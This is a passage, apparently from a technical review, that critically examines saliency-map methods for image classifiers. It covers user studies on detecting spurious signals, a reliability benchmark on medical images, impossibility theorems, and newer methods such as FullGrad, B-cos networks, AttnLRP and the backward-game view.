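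| GBP | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Most of the maps looked similar although their pixel rankings were unrelated, so a developer who only looks at the maps could easily miss the fault. Adebayo and colleagues describe the results as showing no similarity in ranking, but GBP's rankings agreed fairly well even though the two networks had learned different tasks.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and maps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound classifier were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order.

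The first two of those ratings lean towards rejection, and most participants said that the map did not highlight what they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the classifier. Participants rejected the classifiers with the other three faults more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. No reported group saw predictions without maps, so the results can't show how much the maps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a task less familiar to them than identifying dog breeds.

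### Faults that nobody has pointed out

The researchers in that experiment knew that the background was the problem, but a developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands labelled by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal, meaning one with no real connection to the label, to one class in each training set. The signal was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

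To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as spurious if at least 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the signal. For a normal network, fewer than 10 per cent could switch, whichever signal was added. They then compared maps using SSIM. The table gives the results for hospital tags.

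| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand X-rays** | | | | |
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| **Dogs** | | | | |
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
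| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Both networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The ideal map marks only the tag. The maps of spurious networks matched it fairly well, and GBP matched it best. But the maps of normal networks also matched it, although these networks did not rely on the tag. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal than the spurious network's. A developer could therefore see a highlighted tag and reject a sound classifier. Part of the similarity may come from the area around the tag, where the ideal map is zero, because any mostly dark map would match it there.

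Comparing the maps for untagged images represents the situation of a developer who has never seen the tag. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two networks' maps look alike, the developer has no warning. The maps did look alike for GBP, but the other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets. Adebayo and colleagues treat such scores as weak similarity or little more, so their measure doesn't clearly support their conclusion for these methods. However, two sound networks trained separately might also have quite different gradient maps. A developer normally has only one network, and couldn't tell from an unfamiliar pattern in its maps that a hospital tag was the cause.

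All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no distinct object to highlight, and the signals that real classifiers wrongly rely on can lack one too. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. But even if the explanations of sound and defective networks differ measurably, someone who has only the defective network can't make the comparison.

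Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

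| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People with SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one, while the control group did not, so the maps probably made people somewhat more cautious. But their median rating for the spurious classifier was still 3, which is not a rejection, and the warning didn't lower it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test.

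Two other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite also found limited benefits. In one, LRP maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In the other, saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who already suspect that a model relies on a particular visible signal to compute maps for images that contain it, and for the class it might favour. Because the maps can raise false alarms, developers could also remove the signal from the image and check whether the prediction changes.

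### Medical images and newer architectures

Hospitals can't easily use this kind of test on a classifier trained on real scans, so researchers often compare its maps with a doctor's outline of the disease. For the hip-fracture network, a map that highlighted the fracture would have matched a radiologist's outline without showing the scanner's influence.

Another approach measures how a map relates to the classifier's output. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, does this for 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of small medical images. It uses three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image part of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. Four of the six measures reveal or remove pixels in the order of their saliency scores and record the network's output. The fifth checks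 whether the scores predict the effect of adding noise, and the sixth measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods from best to worst on each measure and averaged the ranks. The table gives some of these averages for ImageNet and three sets of CT scans. The last row is Integrated Gradients along randomly chosen paths, which they included as a lower bound.

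| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT-Base, ImageNet | ViT-Base, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| GBP | 4.50 | 5.39 | 6.67 | 4.33 | 7.50 | 5.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.50 | 6.06 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 5.67 | 6.50 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
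| Random paths | 10.33 | 6.50 | 10.17 | 6.44 | 8.83 | 5.72 |

Methods that did well on photographs did not reliably do well on medical images. Grad-CAM had the best average for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the worst on CT scans. The best method also varied by network. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. CLIP and ViT-Base have the same architecture, so how a network is trained also seems to matter.

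Kowsar and colleagues turn these results into a guide for choosing a method, but the random paths cast doubt on the medical part of it. On ImageNet, the random paths came last for all three networks, as a lower bound should. On CT scans they ranked in the middle, and for CLIP they beat five of the ten real methods. The benchmark therefore seems poor at telling good maps from bad ones on these scans. Some of the reported figures also conflict. In the paper's text, Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients tie at 3.33 for ViT-Base on ImageNet, but the results table lists them at 2.17 and 5.17.

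Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to the method's fixed sliding window. But Occlusion had a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window, so there must be another reason.

The benchmark also can't detect GBP's main fault, insensitivity to the class, because none of the benchmark's six measures compares maps for different classes. GBP ranked first for skin images on both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and the guide recommends it for them.

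## Later methods that change the backward pass or the network

Two theorems show that a single saliency map can't have all the properties people want. Some later methods avoid this limitation by scoring more than the pixels or by building a different kind of network. Others keep the network and change the backward pass, partly to handle transformers.

### What a single map can't do

The first theorem comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its output is a plain linear function, *w*·*x* + *b*. The theorem concerns two properties:

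- Weak dependence means that within a region, the map depends only on *w* and *b*, and not on where in the region the image lies. The gradient map has this property.
- Completeness here has a looser meaning than usual. There only has to be some fixed formula that recovers the output from the map and the image.

No method has both properties for every ReLU network. With *D* pixels, a map has *D* numbers, but *w* and *b* together have *D* + 1, so different functions must share a map. For example, with one pixel, the functions *x* and *x* + 5 both have a gradient of 1, and no formula can recover both outputs from it. Using *x* + 5 itself as the second function's score would solve this, but that score changes within the region. (The proof needs an unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with *w* and *b*, because a discontinuous rule could pack *D* + 1 numbers into *D*.)

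Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub> when both inputs are at most 1, and 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The first input goes from less important than the second to more important, although the gradient is (3, 1) at all three points, because the scores also depend on the gradients nearer the baseline.

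The theorem does not apply to networks without biases. Their output equals the sum of each pixel's value times its gradient, so the gradient map has both properties. The two properties are also compatible when the image and the baseline lie in the same region.

The second theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), is about what a user can infer from a map about how a model's output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range. It covers every method that is complete in the usual sense and also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, both qualify. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the range, and that the class of models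 be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Suppose the user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, by looking only at the feature's score. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the lowest over all models with the second. Then

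$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

which is no better than flipping a coin. Three models with a single feature show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, and each model is linear between the points given.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. A and B have the same score, but a small increase in the feature changes their outputs in opposite directions. The same increase has identical effects on A and C, even though their scores are opposite.

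This theorem shows that having both properties doesn't help a user answer this kind of question. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, but Integrated Gradients has both.

The gradient gives the correct answer for small enough changes. How small depends on the model, because a model can be flat at the input and start rising just beyond it, although Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as if one size would work for every model. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, or to ReLU networks without biases, since such networks are not flexible enough to meet the second condition. In these networks, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline equals Input×Gradient (IxG), so dividing a pixel's score by its value gives the exact slope, unless the pixel is black.

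Another option is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a model responds to ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real effects detected. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations required grows exponentially with the number of features.

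Worst cases may be rare among trained networks, so they also tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed only a single pixel at a time, though, and few people use a heat map to learn about one pixel.

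### FullGrad adds the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret respond to their own theorem by giving scores to the biases as well as the pixels. If each bias is treated as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the network has no biases left, and the proof that IxG is complete applies to the enlarged input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

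The full set of scores, called full-gradients, has both properties. Take the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which has one bias of 1 at the output and another inside the ReLU. At *x* = 0.5 the input contributes 0.5, the output bias 1 and the inner bias −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. At *x* = 2 the output bias accounts for the entire output of 1, and the input contributes nothing. Full-gradients need no baseline, but here they don't show how the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

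A modern network has a great many biases, including the running averages in batch normalization, which are often larger than the explicit ones. To get a single picture, the FullGrad map uses the fact that each convolutional filter applies its bias at every position. The bias contributions of filter *c* in layer *l* therefore form a grid, *B<sup>l,c</sup>*, and the map is

$$S(x) = \psi\big(x \odot \nabla_x f\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\big(B^{l,c}\big)$$

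where ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and stretches the grid to the size of the image. This loses much of what the decomposition gained. If one filter's largest contribution is 5 and another's is 0.01, both reach 1 after rescaling. The signs are gone, and so are the biases of the fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the picture is only an approximation and, like any single map, can't have both properties.

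Two tests compared FullGrad with other saliency methods. The first blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels of ImageNet photographs, because removing the highest-scoring ones created artefacts that affected VGG-16's output about as much as random removal did. FullGrad caused the smallest change in the output, ahead of Grad-CAM, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The second was a remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-100, in which removing pixels according to FullGrad's scores lowered accuracy the most.

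A third experiment used the scores to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. FullGrad did poorly with absolute values, but better than every other method without them. However, removing them worsened its results on the first two tests. The FullGrad paper advises users to choose ψ to suit the evaluation measure they care about, so a good score may partly reflect tuning to the test.

They also argue that full-gradients respond to every parameter that affects the output, which is a stronger requirement than the randomization tests make. This is true of the full set of scores, but the picture made by summing them may not visibly change when a parameter does.

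### Networks built to be explained

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the network instead of the saliency method. An ordinary unit computes *w*·*x*, which can be large because *w* is long, even if it points in quite a different direction from *x*. A B-cos unit scales its weight vector to length 1, written *ŵ*, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between *ŵ* and *x*:

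$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w\cdot x)\,\big|\cos(x,\hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

With *B* = 1 the unit is linear. With *B* = 2, weights whose cosine with the input is 0.9 give 81 per cent of the maximum output, and weights whose cosine is 0.3 give 9 per cent. Only weights that point in the same direction as the input reach the maximum. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so the weights turn towards patterns typical of that class.

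For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single one:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Multiplying a class's row of *W*(*x*) by the image, pixel by pixel, gives each pixel's contribution to that class's logit. These contributions sum exactly to the logit because the network has no biases. Each pixel also has three extra channels that hold 1 minus its red, green and blue values, so black pixels can contribute.

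*W*(*x*) reproduces the network's output, but so do many other matrices, and it doesn't give the effect of changing a pixel, although Böhle and colleagues call it a faithful summary of the network. For example, a unit with *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the contributions are (1.8, 0). Raising the second input from 4 to 5 lowers the cosine and reduces the output to 1.54, even though that input's contribution is zero. The IxG scores for the same unit are about (2.95, −1.15), which also sum to 1.8, and the negative score shows that increasing the second input reduces the output.

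The cost in accuracy was small. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs classified correctly.

| Network | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet-121's accuracy to 74.4 per cent. But each neuron in these networks computes two B-cos units and outputs the larger value, so the networks have roughly twice as many weights as the originals. Training and inference also took up to 60 per cent longer than for conventional networks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, raising *B* from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localization but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent.

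In the grid pointing game, played on grids of nine photographs, the contribution maps scored close to the maximum. No other saliency method did as well on the B-cos networks, and none did better on the conventional ones. Guided backpropagation (GBP) would average one ninth if its map were the same for every class, so the high scores show that B-cos maps depend on the class, even though the networks' weights are trained to resemble the input. The maps were blurred only lightly, with a 15-pixel kernel, which makes the scores more impressive than good scores after heavy smoothing. However, this also means that Integrated Gradients was tested without the much wider kernels that Rao and colleagues found it needs. Böhle and Schiele helped to design the grid game, so these results aren't an independent check.

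Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to transformers and to networks with normalization layers in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Normalization layers add biases, so the researchers removed the learned biases and, for batch normalization, the subtraction of the running average. The strongest models exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With many classes, networks with normalization layers tended to rely on evidence against the wrong classes, so the researchers changed the training targets to counter this.

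An attention layer computes a matrix of weights from its inputs, then multiplies transformed versions of those inputs by that matrix. Böhle and colleagues include this matrix in *W*(*x*), so a patch that affects the output only by drawing attention away from other patches gets no credit. The contributions in a B-cos transformer also don't quite sum to the logit, because the network adds a learned code for each patch's position.

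### Converting a trained network or its last layer

Training a large network from scratch just to get better maps often takes too much compute. In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues convert an already trained network. A B-cos unit with *B* = 1 is almost an ordinary linear unit, so the trained weights are a good starting point for fine-tuning the network into the B-cos form. The converted networks had maps about as good as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, often with higher accuracy and a fraction of the training compute. The method also worked on CLIP.

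*How to Probe* (2025), by Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, reports that the quality of saliency maps depended more on how the final classifier was trained than on how the rest of the network was trained, even though the classifier holds less than a tenth of the parameters. Maps were better when the classifier was trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately, than with the usual softmax loss. These results challenge the common assumption that a saliency method can be judged separately from how the network was trained.

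A likely reason is that adding the same function of the input to every logit does not change the softmax loss, so training leaves that function undetermined, and it can distort a gradient map. Binary cross-entropy turns each logit into a probability separately, so adding such a function would change the loss.

Given this finding, part of the improvement over conventional networks may come from the loss, since the B-cos networks were trained with binary cross-entropy, while standard pretrained ImageNet classifiers use softmax. The difference in loss can't explain why the contribution maps beat other methods on the same B-cos network.

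### Relevance through attention

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to existing transformers. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through the values those weights multiply. *Playing the network backward* notes that AttnLRP also passes relevance through the softmax and back to the products that determine the attention weights.

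When the layer multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. For the softmax, let *z<sub>i</sub>* be the attention scores, *s<sub>i</sub>* the weights the softmax makes from them, and *R<sub>i</sub>* the relevance that arrives at each weight. The relevance of score *i* is

$$z_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

This is IxG applied to the softmax, and it has a weakness similar to the one Kindermans and colleagues found by adding a constant to every image. Suppose the scores are (2, 0), so the weights are about (0.88, 0.12), and the first weight receives all the relevance, which is 1. The formula then assigns the scores relevances of about (0.24, 0). Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the attention weights the same, but the formula now gives (0, 0.24). Two transformers that compute the same function can therefore have different maps.

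*Playing the network backward* reports good results for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, but some of its authors work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, where AttnLRP was developed, so the check is not fully independent. The comparison also used photographs that each had one outlined object, so it could not test whether a map changes with the class.

### Splitting a network into two rising parts

When Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network into two without negative weights, both parts are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output, and both are convex. The split rests on the identity

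$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$$

Each unit has two separate streams, *a* for positive evidence and *b* for negative evidence. When evidence passes to the next layer, a positive weight leaves it in the same stream and a negative weight moves it to the other.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, with input (2, 1), the first hidden unit computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Here *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so the unit passes on the pair (2, 1), whose difference is its usual output of 1. The second unit computes −*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Its ReLU output is 0, but the split network passes on (2, 2). This pair preserves the fact that the unit received evidence on both sides, which an ordinary ReLU discards.

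Without subtraction, the values grow much larger with each layer. Zimmermann and Loho limit this growth in the forward pass by scaling both streams or shifting them by the same amount. In the backward pass, they subtract α times the product of the absolute weights. At α = 0.5 the result is proportional to the ordinary gradient, and at α = 0 it is the gradient of the split network. SplitCAM uses α = 0.4.

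The table shows some of the results for VGG-16. Selectivity and pixel flipping both measure the output as the test removes the highest-scoring parts of the image. Lower is better for selectivity and sensitivity, and higher is better for the others. LayerCAM is SplitCAM's counterpart on the original network.

| Map | Selectivity | Pixel flipping | Share inside outline | Brightest pixel on object | Maximum sensitivity |
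|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 4.720 | 1.794 | 0.651 | 0.912 | 0.389 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 2.727 | 2.404 | 0.563 | 0.836 | 1.012 |
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 4.711 | 1.590 | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0.456 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.792 | 2.474 | 0.576 | 0.798 | 2.656 |
| GBP, layer 2 | 3.276 | 2.302 | 0.632 | 0.883 | 0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.838 | 1.851 | 0.554 | 0.797 | 1.069 |
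| Random | 3.570 | 1.585 | 0.425 | 0.458 | – |

Zimmermann and Loho claim state-of-the-art results for faithfulness, robustness and localization. Of the three SplitCAM versions in the table, the one with the best selectivity was the worst at locating objects and the least stable, so no version led on all three properties. LayerCAM did better than SplitCAM at pixel flipping. GBP's maps hardly depend on the class, yet it came close to SplitCAM on both localization measures, so those measures would not reveal the same fault in SplitCAM. Random scores had better selectivity than Integrated Gradients and two of the three SplitCAM versions, which suggests that selectivity partly reflects how much scattered holes in the image confuse the network. SplitLRP, the paper's other main method, failed the randomization test.

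They also trained small networks on MNIST, each built as the difference of two convex parts, with the second part receiving an inverted image. The gradient of the first part marked strokes that were present, and the gradient of the second marked strokes that were missing. They present this only as a proof of concept.

### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the network backward* describes gradients and LRP as games in which two players walk from the output back to the pixels. The walk stops at any unit that was inactive. Otherwise it continues to a unit below, and the turn passes to the other player if the connecting weight is negative. A pixel's score is the total weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total for the second player.

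For class A of the two-pixel network, the first pixel gets a total of 4 from one player and 1 from the other, and the second pixel gets 0 and 5. The differences, 3 and −5, are the gradient. The gradient map shows only these differences, while the game also keeps each player's totals.

In a second version, the players choose their route. If the inputs to a unit make positive contributions *c<sub>i</sub>*, a player moves to input *i* with probability

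$$\pi_i = \frac{c_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j c_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature τ of 1, this gives the LRP rule that weights positive shares by α and negative shares by β. Contributions of 1 and 3 then have probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent. At τ = 0.3, the probabilities are about 2.5 and 97.5 per cent, so nearly all the relevance follows the strongest path. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates the map on the object.

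The game describes LRP but does not fix its flaws. With α = 1, β = 0 and a temperature of 1, it produces exactly the z-plus map, which is insensitive to the upper layers. The game's newer settings change the maps. For example, one way of randomizing the choice between stopping and continuing gives the gradients of the softplus network that Dombrowski and colleagues recommended.

The paper also measures the distance between the path distributions of two networks. As the layers were randomized, this distance distinguished the trained network from the randomized ones even when their maps looked alike. This helps researchers study what a backward pass computes, but users who see only the map won't notice a change in the paths that leaves the map the same.

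For transformers, the game holds the attention weights fixed, as B-cos networks do. Using ordinary gradients through the attention layers instead lowered the share of relevance inside the object's outline from 0.711 to 0.624. A map that traces relevance only through the values may locate objects better, but it can't show why the network attended to them. The paper builds on the decomposition into monotone parts, and its code is in a repository under Zimmermann's name, so it doesn't independently test that method.

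### What each method costs

| Method | Extra computation | Training | Accuracy | Network the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | None beyond one backward pass | None | Unchanged | The original |
| B-cos | Up to 60 per cent more time | From scratch | −1.9 to +0.6 points on ImageNet in the first study | A new one |
| Converted B-cos | That of a B-cos network | Fine-tuning | Often higher than B-cos from scratch | The converted one |
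| New final classifier | None afterwards | Last part only | Can change | Original features with a new classifier |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | None | Unchanged | The original |
| Monotone split | Two streams at high numerical precision | None | Unchanged | The original, rewritten |
| Backward game | One modified backward pass, more for some settings | None | Unchanged | The original, with attention held fixed |

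Retraining is reasonable for a developer who has not yet released a classifier, but it doesn't help a hospital explain a diagnosis its current classifier has already made. A converted network can agree with the original on nearly every scan and still rely on different pixels. Its map is therefore evidence about the old diagnosis only if someone also tests the original network, for example by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the original's output changes.
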